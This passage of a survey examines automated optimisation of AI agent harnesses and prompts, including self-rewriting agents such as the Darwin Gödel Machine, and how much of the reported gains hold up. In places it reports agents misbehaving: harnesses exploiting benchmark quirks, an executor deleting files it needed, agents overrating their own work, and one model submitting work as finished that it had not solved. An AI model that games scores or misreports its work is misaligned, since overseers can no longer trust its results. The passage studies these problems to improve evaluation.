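3. It adds pairs of very similar examples that have different labels.

The pairs show the executor where one label ends and another begins. For a violent theft, the prompt might put a robbery next to an ordinary theft. The same search also found a harness that averaged 40.1%, about as good as ACE, with roughly an eighth of the winner's added context. This harness calls the executor twice. The first call produces a draft answer from five similar examples. The harness then finds five examples with the same label as the draft and five with other labels, and the second call asks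 the executor to keep or change its answer.

In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer used its access to past attempts to work out why candidates failed. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the executor to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Since both used the new prompt, the proposer inferred that it had led the executor to delete files it still needed. The next candidate restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes, and scored 63.3%. After three more unsuccessful changes to the prompt and the control loop, the proposer left both alone and only added information. The seventh candidate runs one command before the executor's first turn and adds to the prompt a list of the files in the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. Agents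 usually spend their first two to four turns finding this out. This candidate added about 80 lines of code and was the best of the run.

The proposer's reasoning about the prompt is sensible, and scores alone would not have supported it. But the proposer also interpreted very small differences. The gap between 63.3% and 64.4% is about one run in 90, which is too small to show whether the bug fixes helped or hurt.

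### Three other designs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own code. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model makes small repairs to the harness it runs in. HarnessFlow (Hong and colleagues) keeps Meta-Harness's free editing but adds a rule for choosing the parent.

| Design | What the proposer sees | What it may edit | Which candidates survive |
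|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | All earlier code, scores and traces, as files | The whole harness | All that run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code and the logs of its own test runs | Its own code, but not the search procedure | All that can still edit code |
| Self-Harness | Groups of similar failures, successes to preserve, summaries of past edits | Marked parts of one configuration file | Edits that raise the score on one set of cases and do not lower it on the other |
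| HarnessFlow | All earlier code, scores and traces, and a library of ready-made parts | The whole harness | All that run, but only the top five can be parents |

### Archives of agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, introduced a simpler version of this search. A "meta agent", which never changes, reads an archive of earlier agents, proposes a new design and writes it as code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, and can try up to five times to repair code that fails. Every finished agent then enters the archive with its scores.

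In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark. The search started with one agent that could run commands and edit files, and produced 80 more in about two weeks. An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score, falls with the number of children it already has, and never reaches zero. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test runs and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task to carry out on its own code.

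A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. To save money, the system first tests each child on 10 tasks. A child that passes gets 50 more, and one that solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two gets 200 in total.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changes included a more precise editing tool and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Progress was slower when the agent could build only on its latest version, or when the original agent did all the rewriting, as in ADAS. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%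 on the 50 tasks used in the search, but the best agent solved only 30.7% of the full set.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. It guides the search by measuring how productive whole lineages of agents are (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

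### Small repairs and regression tests

Self-Harness uses the same model to propose edits and to carry out the tasks, without help from a stronger one. It first runs the model on a set of tasks and groups the failures. Two failures go in the same group only if they match on what the checker rejected, what the agent did wrong and how that mistake led to the rejection, because two runs can time out for different reasons and need different repairs. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures.

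The system tests every edit on those tasks and on a second set whose traces the proposer never sees. It accepts the edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. If several edits qualify, it merges them. The accepted edits were often simple. One added an instruction for the executor to create a first version of the required file early. Another interrupted the executor after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself.

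The table shows pass rates on the second set before and after the search.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The set that the paper calls held-out is used to choose which edits to keep, so it is a validation set, and its scores probably overstate the gains. It is also unsurprising that all nine scores went up, because the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers a score. On Terminal-Bench 2, the set seems to have only 21 tasks, each attempted twice. If every attempt were independent, an edit with no effect would still pass the acceptance rule a little over a quarter of the time.

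*CoTrace* (2026) improves the harness and the model's weights in turn. Of 17 candidate harnesses that had won their own searches, only 9 improved the score on a separate set of tasks, and the average gain was less than a fifth of a task. A further test is therefore useful mainly for rejecting candidates that won by luck.

### Edits with predictions

Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering also checks edits one at a time, but the proposer must first predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. One agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task and an overview of the benchmark. The proposer starts from these reports and can check them against the original traces. In the next round, the system compares the proposer's predictions with the results and reverses edits that did not work.

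The proposer predicted the benefits of its edits much better than the harm. About 34% of the tasks it predicted it would fix did start passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with about 5% for random guesses.

Edits that help separately may not help as much together. When Lin and colleagues added the new memory, tools and middleware to the starting harness one at a time, the score rose by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, or 11.1 in total. The new system prompt on its own lowered it by 2.3 points. The complete harness gained only 7.3 points, partly because several components made the executor check its work again. These results are a reason for caution about how Self-Harness merges edits, since its published procedure tests them separately before adopting the combination.

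### HarnessFlow's tree search

HarnessFlow arranges its candidates in a tree, with an edge from each harness to the ones made from it. At each step, it takes the five harnesses with the best validation scores and picks one as the parent with probability

$$\pi(i) = 0.65\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + 0.35\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the validation score of harness $i$, $d_i$ is the number of children it already has, and the sums cover the five harnesses. The first term favours high scores. Hong and colleagues set $\tau$ to about one standard error of the score, so a lead of that size makes a harness about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen under this term, while a much smaller lead has little effect. The second term favours less-explored harnesses, giving one with four children a fifth of the weight of one with none.

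HarnessFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs. In the usual version, results from further down the tree change the estimated value of earlier positions. HarnessFlow instead keeps each harness's own measured score and updates only the counts and the stored evidence. The proposer can still read and copy code from any branch, including harnesses outside the top five.

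Hong and colleagues compared HarnessFlow with Meta-Harness on six benchmarks. Both methods had the same starting harness, the same coding agent as proposer and 15 candidates each. The winners were scored on separate test tasks. The starting harnesses averaged 58.6%, Meta-Harness 65.5% and HarnessFlow 69.5%. HarnessFlow's library of 21 ready-made modules explains only part of its lead. On the three benchmarks where the team removed the library, HarnessFlow still averaged 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for Meta-Harness.

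The selection rule seems to matter more. The team tested it on three benchmarks, including two from the library test. HarnessFlow averaged 79.3% with the full rule, 73.9% with only the first term and 73.7% with only the second, while Meta-Harness averaged 73.4%. Combining the two terms therefore accounts for almost all of HarnessFlow's lead over Meta-Harness, if a second search would give similar results. The reported margins of error come from running each finished harness five times, so they do not measure how much results vary between searches.

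### Does reading the traces help?

The strongest evidence for raw traces comes from the classification task in *Meta-Harness*. The proposer's best harness reached 41.3% when the proposer saw only the code and scores of past candidates. Adding model-written summaries gave 38.7%, and adding the full traces instead gave 56.7%. *EMHO* (2026), which optimises agents that navigate simulated spaces, reports a similar pattern. Its proposer reached 76.7 with both traces and a history of past edits, less with either one removed, and 63.3 with only the current harness and its score.

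Hong and colleagues measured clear gains for Meta-Harness, but Park and colleagues found much less benefit when they tested it against their own system, AutoSaddler. Meta-Harness barely changed the score on GAIA2 (53.0% to 53.2%), raised it on Terminal-Bench 2 (40.0% to 43.3%) and lowered it on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large software repairs (37.3% to 35.3%). GEPA, which changed only the prompts, reached 42.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. Park and colleagues ran only one search per method, and they were comparing a rival system with their own.

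The choice of test cases may explain much of the disagreement. Both experiments that favour traces report scores on the search cases, which also produced the traces. Hong and colleagues used separate test tasks, but drew them at random from the same benchmarks. Park and colleagues tested on different groups of tasks, such as repairs to software projects that the search had never touched. A lesson about one project's quirks would help on the search cases and on other tasks from the same benchmarks, but could do harm on a different group of tasks.

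Results from Park and colleagues' system, AutoSaddler, support this explanation. Its proposer investigates traces closely, and replacing that investigation with a single model call lowered the GAIA2 score from 62.0% to 57.8%. Keeping the investigation but removing the validation set and the review of each edit's effects lowered the score to 50.6%, below that of the starting harness. Detailed traces seem to help a proposer find changes that work on the cases it has read, but the search still needs other cases to test which of those changes work elsewhere.

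### Practical lessons

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses that would let small, cheap models do routine office tasks. One of their harnesses includes a few lines of code that stop the executor from sending the same person exactly the same message twice. They also report several lessons, which they drew from their experience building the system rather than from controlled comparisons.

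Converting the traces into tidy text for the proposer sometimes removed the details that explained a failure, and the raw files worked better. A proposer without a record of past edits kept rediscovering the same fixes. Examples of successful runs by stronger models did not consistently help, nor did handwritten advice on which repair suits which failure.

Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash as the proposer made more iterations affordable, but the diagnoses and final harnesses were worse. Ursekar and colleagues built their benchmark to compare models as proposers. Self-Harness shows that a fairly small model can still improve its own harness, at least when the system has sorted the failures for it and limited what it can edit.

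Meta-Harness puts most weight on the proposer's written instructions, reporting from experience that improving them helped more than changing the number of iterations or candidates. It recommends stating what the proposer must produce and must not touch, and letting the proposer decide how to diagnose problems. It also suggests using a small set of search cases that are difficult for the starting harness, since the search has little to improve if most cases already pass.

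Yang, Zhao and colleagues also recommend running several independent searches instead of one long one, because a single search tends to stay near its early ideas. They ran three for each combination of task and model and kept the harness with the best validation score. Results vary between searches, and AutoSaddler scored 62.0% on GAIA2 in its first run but 58.6% in its second. However, picking the best of several also favours candidates that scored well by luck, so the final harness needs testing on a holdout that none of the searches has used.

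## How much do optimised prompts and harnesses really improve agents?

Most reported gains are measured against the agent that the search started from, and many are measured on tasks that the search had already used. Some controlled studies published in 2026 give the original agent the same number of attempts, others test the new harness on fresh tasks, and one puts a larger model in the old harness. Most of these studies find much smaller gains, even though they accept the benchmarks' scores as accurate.

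### Comparison with repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier research on two points. A harness search runs the agent many times on each task, but researchers usually compare the result with an agent that had only one attempt. Researchers also tend to search and report final scores on the same benchmark, so the proposer has already seen how the agent did on the final test tasks.

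Wang and colleagues addressed the first complaint by giving four methods the same budget of five rollouts per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of Terminal-Bench 2 with 28 of its 89 tasks repaired. All four methods started with a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line.

- **Parallel sampling** runs the starting harness five times independently and picks one result.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the starting harness, but each attempt begins with a summary of the one before.
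- **Harness evolution** uses Lin and colleagues' system to revise one harness that all the tasks share.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task.

The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent never sees the benchmark's unit tests, so the model has to judge its own work. In the other two columns, the test results guide the revisions and the choice of answer.

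| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. The method normally relies on test results, so removing them put it at a serious disadvantage. With tests, a single attempt using the evolved harness scored only 2.1 points higher than a single attempt using the original.

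The middle column makes parallel sampling look better than it should, because its 82.0 counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The fairer comparison is with harness evolution's 79.0. Most of that three-point gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, with which parallel sampling scored 74.1 and harness evolution 64.6. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution was ahead, 89.3 to 87.1. The results show that retrying explains most of harness evolution's apparent gains, but not that evolution is always worse than retrying.

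*Harness-Delta Attribution* applies the same idea to 25 combinations of benchmark, executor and search method. It gives the starting harness as much computation per task as the evolved one, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts, and measures how much of the gain this reproduces. It also switches off any parts of the evolved harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, extra computation accounted for 14% of the gain on average and benchmark quirks for 54%, leaving at most a third for general improvement.

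Computation accounted for a much larger share of the gain on CREATE, a creativity benchmark that rewards long lists of varied answers, where extra attempts reproduced between half and all of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, neither explanation accounted for much. However, some of the unexplained gain was not real improvement, because two of the five harnesses with significant gains on SWE-bench scored below the starting harness on new tasks.

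### A simpler search for prompts

For prompt optimisers, the corresponding control is a search without reflection. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) shows a model a few random training examples, asks it to write a prompt, and scores that prompt on a small validation set. Chen repeats this process and keeps the best prompt. The model never reads a trace or revises an earlier prompt. Chen compares this method with GEPA on six benchmarks, including the four in Agrawal and colleagues' first preprint.

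With GPT-4.1 mini, the starting prompts averaged 50.2 on the test questions. GEPA and the simple search both reached 61.1, but the simple search used 55% fewer rollouts. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 62.5 and the simple search 62.1. Prompt optimisation produced a sizeable gain on new questions from the same benchmarks, but little of the average gain seems to depend on reading traces or evolutionary search.

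GEPA kept an advantage on HotpotQA, where it scored 65.0 with GPT-4.1 mini and the simple search scored 59.0. The simple search reached 63.7 with six times as many rollouts. This fits the idea that written feedback helps most when an agent works in several steps and any of them could have gone wrong.

The tie slightly overstates how well the simple search did. On HoVer, Chen reports a run with 7,068 rollouts because a run with 620 had done badly. Using the smaller run would have lowered the simple search's average for GPT-4.1 mini by 1.5 points. The results also come from single runs, so close ones could easily change order if the runs were repeated.

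### Tasks that the search has not seen

Wang and colleagues tested their second complaint by dividing Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2 both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, this test could miss a real improvement of a few points, but it rules out the larger gains that would make such a search clearly worthwhile.

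*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports similar problems with two of the best-known systems, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness. They scored below the starting harness on held-out tests in half of their 24 combinations of harness and benchmark, and lost about ten points in the worst case. The paper proposes a rival method, so its versions of the older systems may understate how well they perform.

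*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), a larger study, directly measures the difference between old and new tasks. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finishing levels in few moves compared with people.

Each model built a harness from a nearly empty folder, played five development games with it, read the records and revised the code. It then played, read and revised once more, producing three versions in all. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each went through this process three times, which gave 27 independent lines of development. Lehmann and Vahdati scored every version on the five development games and 20 others, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

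After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the other 20 games. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with a useful one. The difference between the two gains is clearer, at 5.62 points with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The two sets of games had almost the same scores before the revisions.

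The averages include both large gains and large losses. One revision by GPT-5.6 Sol reorganised the harness's memory and action budget, and raised the score on the 20 games from 29 to 54. In another line of development, two revisions cut the cost of a game from $31 to $7 but also lowered the score from 44 to 22. Some of the smaller changes are noise, since the scores from ten evaluations of one finished harness had a standard deviation of four points.

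The instructions allowed the models to keep the existing harness, but every one of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines. If Lehmann and Vahdati had kept whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, the gain on the other 20 games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it takes almost no extra work to apply.

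Better harnesses for these games exist. One that people helped design scores 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5, whereas the harnesses that Opus 5 revised by itself averaged 40 on the 20 games. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first harness's designers used all the public games when making their choices.

### Games where adapting the harness works

Wang and colleagues found large gains on the same benchmark with an easier test. Their agent could write itself notes, skills and tools while playing a game, and they scored it on that same game, so the harness did not have to help anywhere else. With a budget of 2,000 moves, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 across the 25 public games, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play in a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2, compared with 21.1. Both are relative gains of about 80%.

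Memory accounted for less than half of this improvement. With Opus 4.8, notes alone raised the score to 59.3, and adding skills and tools brought it to 77.5. The agents wrote small programs for jobs such as comparing two screens or marking a route. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to a perfect score.

On five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, the average relative gain was 11% over 12 hours of play. The starting harnesses here were Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had already tuned for these models.

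In these experiments, harness scaling beat sequential refinement. The experiments did not test harness evolution, which produces a single harness for all tasks. The results therefore support letting an agent adapt its tools to a long task with plenty of feedback, and they don't contradict Lehmann and Vahdati's finding that lessons from five games carry over poorly to other games.

### More reliable success, or new abilities?

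A higher average can mean that an agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, or that it solves tasks it couldn't solve before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* calls the first elicitation and the second expansion, and separates them using pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose harness A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while harness B solves every task 30% of the time. A has the better pass@1, by 50% to 30%. With ten attempts, A still solves 50% and B reaches 97%. To estimate pass@k, researchers run the agent $n$ times on each of $N$ tasks and count the successes $c_i$ on task $i$:

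$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-c_i-j}{n-j}$$

The product is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $n$ contain no success on task $i$.

The clearest case of elicitation comes from LawBench, where the task is to name the criminal charges in a case. *Elicitation or Expansion?* used Meta-Harness to optimise a harness for GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the starting harness. With one attempt, the smaller model scored 44.0%, 16.05 points higher than the larger one. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the larger model led by 60% to 56%.

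Four cases out of 100 is a narrow lead, but comparing the small model with its own starting point leads to the same conclusion. The new harness raised the model's pass@1 by 25 points, and 21 of those came from cases the model had already solved at least once in the old harness. With 64 attempts per case, the model solved 56 cases in the new harness and 53 in the old one.

Elicitation can still be very useful. Someone who asks for the charges once and cannot check the answer benefits from the 25 points and has no use for pass@64. Coverage matters more when a test can pick out the successful attempt, as in programming, or when developers want successful examples to train on.

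The new harnesses did less well on the hardest tasks than the averages suggest. On HotpotQA, the optimised harnesses raised Qwen3 8B's average score with one attempt above that of Qwen3 32B, a model four times larger. But with 128 attempts at each of the 41 questions labelled hard, the smaller model solved 29 in its starting harness and 29 or 30 in the optimised ones. The larger model solved 32. Giving hard questions more weight in the search raised the success rate per attempt from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number solved stayed at 30.

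The gap of two questions is too small to conclude much about the larger model's advantage. The smaller model's lack of improvement is more informative, because all 40 candidates from one search scored below the larger model on this set. On AppWorld, the benchmark of chores in simulated apps, the number of hard tasks solved rose from 52 to between 56 and 58 out of 63, although the same model also solved 58 when run at high reasoning effort.

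One HotpotQA question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, shows how a harness can make a task solvable. The starting harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The optimised harness instead searched for the intermediate answer it had just found. It reached the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. The executor could evidently already answer the question when given the article. Harnesses have fewer chances to help in this way on a classification task, where the agent can't search for more information about the case.

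The same paper also tried its classification harness on three new datasets. With 64 attempts, it solved a smaller share of tasks than the starting harness on all three, by 6 to 11 points. This is partly because the harness's code selects a prompt that allows several answers, separated by semicolons, when a dataset has many short labels. That suits criminal cases with more than one charge, but one of the new datasets, on requests from bank customers, accepts only one label per request.

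### Stronger starting harnesses leave less to gain

The size of a gain also depends on how bad the starting harness was. In their benchmark, Ursekar and colleagues combined five proposer models with three coding tools each and ran every combination three times on four tasks, for 180 runs in all. To compare tasks, they divide each gain by the room for improvement:

$$g = \frac{S(H^+) - S(H_0)}{1 - S(H_0)}$$

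Here $S(H_0)$ is the holdout score of the starting harness and $S(H^+)$ is the holdout score of the final one. A value of 0.5 means the search closed half the distance to a perfect score. For two of the tasks, Ursekar and colleagues repeated the whole experiment from stronger and weaker starting points. GAIA consists of multi-step questions for a general assistant, and OpenCode is a publicly available coding agent.

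| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub that answers nothing | 0.000 | 0.310 |
| | OpenCode | 0.475 | 0.163 |
| | Working research agent | 0.596 | 0.023 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Stub that solves nothing | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| | Simple command loop | 0.241 | 0.132 |
| | OpenCode | 0.380 | 0.019 |

The average improvement was only about one percentage point when optimisation started from the strongest harnesses. Some proposers did better. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code closed 19% of the gap on GAIA when it started from the research agent, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra made that agent worse with all three coding tools.

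I also compare these results with five off-the-shelf harnesses that anyone can download. For each task, I take the best of the 15 combinations of proposer and coding tool, averaged over its three runs, and the best of the five off-the-shelf harnesses. On the enterprise documents, the combination scored about 0.78 and the off-the-shelf harness 0.73. On BrowseComp-Plus, the set of research questions, the scores were 0.76 and 0.70. The off-the-shelf harness scored higher on the other two tasks, with 0.61 against 0.45 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.51 against 0.45 on GAIA.

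Some of the gains reflect extra computation. The harnesses Opus 5 wrote for the document questions used 1.1 to 2.6 million tokens per question, while GPT-5.6 Terra's used about half a million and gained less than half as much. Ursekar and colleagues' normalised gain doesn't adjust for token use.

In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness scored lower on the holdout than the best validation score during the search. This is partly because picking the highest score favours lucky candidates.

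### Other executors

Developers replace models often, so a harness is more valuable if it also works with the next model. Ursekar and colleagues ran every final harness, unchanged, with two executors that the search had not used. The table averages the normalised gains of all 15 combinations.

| Task | Executor in the search | New executors |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise documents | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.47 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.04; Grok Build 0.1: 0.24 |
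| BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.30 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.10; Grok Build 0.1: 0.01 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Grok Build 0.1: 0.13 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.02; GPT-OSS-120B: 0.03 |

At best, the new executors kept about half of the gain, and in several cases almost none. Part of the original gain presumably came from fixes specific to one model. For instance, one revision in the search described at the start recovered tool calls that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written in the wrong place, which doesn't help a model that writes them correctly.

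GAIA is an exception because its starting harness scores zero with every executor, so any working replacement counts as a gain. On GAIA, most of the harnesses by Claude and Kimi models scored higher with the new executors. Some others failed completely because they sent settings that the new model's API rejected. Every GAIA harness by GPT-5.6 Sol had this problem with one of the two new executors.

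Lehmann and Vahdati also tested a few harnesses with a different model playing than the one that built them. The weaker Terra and Luna models scored no higher with harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol, so their own limits seem to have kept their scores low. Harnesses built by Claude Sonnet still scored near zero when Sol played, so the problem there was the code.

### Longer searches and better proposers

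Evidence on whether longer searches help is mixed. *Evo-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for models as proposers, extended the search from 24 to 48 hours, and both models it tested improved steadily. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* found no such pattern across methods, and the one that used the most rollouts was not the best. When Chen tripled the simple prompt search's budget on a set of maths problems, validation scores rose but test scores fell.

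Newer proposers have helped more reliably. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive models from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, released between November 2025 and July 2026, as proposers on the document questions and GAIA. In every series, the latest model achieved a larger gain than the earliest. When the same proposer was run repeatedly on the same task, the runs that produced more output did no better. Disappointing averages from early 2026 may therefore understate what current proposers can do, although newer models also tend to need less help from a harness as executors.

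### When optimisation pays

Optimisation is most likely to help on tasks where the agent keeps making the same mistake and a short rule or a few lines of code can prevent it. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-only world, with a small 7-billion-parameter executor. They divided the prompt into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking and correcting itself.

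Evolving the whole prompt with 64 rollouts left the success rate on 134 new tasks at 64.2%. Evolving only the self-correction rules, with 32 rollouts, raised it to 76.1%. The rules told the agent not to repeat an action that had no effect, and to open a closed container before taking something out of it. A second search on the same rules, with 64 rollouts, reached 72.4%, a gain that was not statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, no part of the prompt improved results when evolved. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring mistake there that a general rule could fix.

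*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) describes cases where a search is unlikely to help. If the executor lacks the necessary knowledge, a better prompt can't supply it. On 190 difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 iterations without accepting a new prompt. Better wording also can't help if the output limit cuts the answer off. When Yang and Li limited answers to 150 tokens, all six approaches they tried scored at the bottom of the scale. They argue that prompts can fix misread instructions and badly formatted answers. Many of their experiments used only 20 test examples, so their failure to find gains with a strong reasoning model on three business tasks is weaker evidence.

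A developer can check for these problems with little effort by reading a few dozen failures before starting a search. The *Blow Out* question would have looked fixable, because the second query was always a copy of the question. Trying an off-the-shelf harness and a stronger model first also makes sense, since neither requires any search.

The choice between a search and repeated attempts also depends on how many tasks the agent will handle, because a search runs once while repeated attempts add rollouts to every task. Hong and colleagues' searches took about 8,000 rollouts per benchmark. If the new harness does as well in one attempt as the old one did in five, a search of that size saves rollouts overall once the agent has handled 2,000 tasks. The saving disappears if the new harness itself makes several attempts at each task, like the final document answerer in Ursekar and colleagues'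 example, which makes six.

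## Why are cheap fitness scores used, and how do they come apart from quality?

Most results so far come from benchmarks with stored answers or automatic tests. A developer who wants to improve an agent for some other job has to supply a way to score fitness, and the search will repeat that scoring thousands of times. This usually rules out the most trustworthy measurements, such as having an expert check each answer.

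### The cost of measuring the real thing

Even a simple comparison between two candidates takes many rollouts, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose both candidates succeed at about rate $p$, and each gets $n$ independent rollouts. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.5$, a difference of three percentage points between two candidates equals two standard errors only when each has had about 2,200 rollouts. Running both on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but few searches come close to it. Hong and colleagues gave each harness about 500 rollouts, even though their searches were expensive.

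Some qualities are slow to measure even once. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematical results from AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, with engineering problems. A computer can check the mathematical results in under a second. Testing a fast-charging method on a physical battery takes about four days, and simulating one design for controlling traffic in a large data centre takes 11 to 27 hours. An agent that gives tax advice is also slow to evaluate if the only real test is whether the advice holds up months later.

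Searches therefore use something cheaper. The table lists five common choices.

| Proxy | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | Words that the output shares with a reference text | Whether the output is true, complete or usable |
| Model judge | How well the output meets written criteria, in a language model's opinion | Faults the model misses, and anything the output doesn't show |
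| The agent's own preference | Which version the agent expects to work better | Whether it does work better |
| A small subset of tasks | Real performance on a few cases | Performance on all the others |
| A learned predictor | Resemblance to earlier candidates with known scores | Whatever is new about this candidate |

The subset differs from the rest because it measures the right thing, only not often enough, so adding cases reduces its errors.

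A model judge can seem more reliable than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of two graders who agree on 90 of 100 outputs. They pass the same 85 and fail the same 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. Because each grader passes 90% of the outputs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If one grader is a careful person and the other is a model judge, the judge has passed half the outputs that the person rejected. A search that produces more outputs of that kind will not lose points for them.

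Asking the agent which version it prefers takes even fewer resources, but agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents wrote programs that look for patterns in DNA, and in some versions of the experiment they had to predict a range for each program's score. The real score fell within the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and most misses were below the range. The predictions did not improve during a run. Jarmak reports a related gap in coding, where one model submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them.

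Learned predictors can also be worse than no proxy. Liu and colleagues tried a standard statistical model that estimates a program's quality from its similarity to programs already tested. In four of five engineering problems, the search did worse with this predictor than without it, given the same number of real evaluations. They suggest that programs with similar code can behave very differently.

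### A worked case: Hermes Agent Self-Evolution

Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, keeps instructions for particular jobs in text files called skills. The "arxiv" skill, for instance, explains how to search an online archive of research papers. A companion project, Hermes Agent Self-Evolution, uses GEPA or MIPROv2 to rewrite these files. SourcePulse's *hermes-agent-self-evolution* puts the cost at $2 to $10 per run.

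Three shortcuts keep the price low. A language model invents test tasks from the skill file, each with a short description of the expected behaviour. The fitness score is the word overlap between the agent's output and that description. The holdout set contains 5 to 10 of these tasks.

Tasks generated from the skill file share its mistakes and omissions. If the file describes an outdated command, the expected behaviour probably will too, so a rewrite that corrects the command could lose points. The holdout is too small to detect modest changes, and it uses the same kind of score, so any fault in the score affects it too.

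In this invented example of what keyword overlap rewards, the task is to find recent papers on protein folding, and the description of the expected behaviour contains six keywords: query, API, sort, date, titles and links. The table shows how three possible outputs score on two simple measures.

| Output | Share of the keywords present | Keywords as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| "Query API, sort date, titles, links." | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
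| "I could not query the API, so I could not sort titles by date or find links." | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| A correct 60-word answer that lists papers and happens to use four of the keywords | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/60 = 0.07 |

Both measures put the correct answer last. A search would therefore favour any version of the skill that produces shorter outputs and keeps them close to the wording of the task.

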